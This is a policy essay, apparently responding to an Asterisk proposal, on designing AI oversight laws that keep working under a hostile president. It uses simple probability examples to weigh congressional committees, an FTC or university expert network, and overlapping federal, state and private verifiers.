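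A House select committee on AI would help with neglect, because one group of members and staff would be responsible for noticing that tests had stopped. But the select committee on China could not write legislation, and an AI committee might have the same limit if the existing chairs protect their jurisdiction. The House also has to renew a select committee every two years, so the AI committee could lose its staff in January 2029, just as a new president takes office. A permanent technical office would preserve their knowledge better.

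Asterisk's more ambitious proposal would give state attorneys general, state regulators and courts access to a network of federally funded technical experts. The network would be based at the Federal Trade Commission, which has had a dedicated office of technologists since 2023 and already shares consumer complaints with the states. The law would require the commission to help on neutral terms.

Choosing the Federal Trade Commission is a mistake if the aim is to survive a hostile president. Trump can dismiss its members, and its chairman helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The commission could send its best experts to friendly states or tell California that none were available. Grants to several universities would be safer, particularly if Congress fixed each state's share by formula. The president could still try to withhold the money, but each state would have a clear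 claim to a specific sum and a reason to sue.

Asterisk concedes that its version would probably need a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber, because Republicans tend to oppose giving regulators more help with lawsuits. Several state attorneys general could start without Congress by sharing a small technical team. They already cooperate on large consumer cases, and a joint team would cost each office much less than hiring its own specialists.

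### Whether AI laws should work without the executive

Asterisk argues that AI laws should keep working even when the executive does not, as an aircraft can still land after losing an engine. Critics can object that scattered authority slows good policy and lets each body blame another. That objection holds for only some powers.

Suppose a developer hides a dangerous test result, and a federal authority, a state attorney general and a private verifier each have an independent 50% chance of discovering it. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 87.5%. If the president shuts down the federal work, that chance falls to 75%, whereas it would fall to zero if the federal authority were the only body looking.

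Now suppose that all three bodies must approve a model before release, and each independently has a 90% chance of approving a safe one on time. The developer gets all three approvals on time in about 73% of cases. If one body stops answering, the developer cannot release the model. Legislators can therefore give several bodies the power to investigate, publish and sue without slowing developers down much, but requiring approval from every body adds delay and gives each one a veto.

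Scattering authority also makes abuse more likely, because the more officials can act alone against a company, the greater the chance that at least one will do so for political reasons. A weak lawsuit by a state attorney general causes expense and bad publicity, but a judge decides the case before the company pays a penalty. An official who can halt a model immediately could do much more damage. Congress could therefore give that power to only one federal official, who could also act fastest in an emergency, and let other bodies check its use.

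The objection about blame is harder to answer. Each of the three bodies may put in less effort if it expects the others to look. If each body's chance of finding the hidden result fell from 50% to 20%, the three together would find it about 49% of the time, slightly less often than one body working at full effort. Voters might not correct this, since the survey by Jin and colleagues suggests that many would blame whichever level of government the other party runs.

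When several bodies share oversight, each can cite another's work as an excuse for not doing its own. A law can make this excuse less convincing by giving each body a different duty with a deadline. The verifier might have to deliver its report within 60 days, the federal authority to publish a response 14 days later, and the state attorney general to explain each year which reported violations the office did not pursue. It would then be clear which body had missed a deadline, and overlapping oversight would still help find hidden dangers.

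The calculation also assumes that the bodies fail independently. A president who withholds federal licenses, classifies the evidence and persuades Congress to displace state law could disable all three. State-approved verifiers would still be able to work without federal licenses, and developers would still have to publish their own reports if the government classified its evidence. But a federal law that preempted both state requirements without replacing them would end both safeguards.
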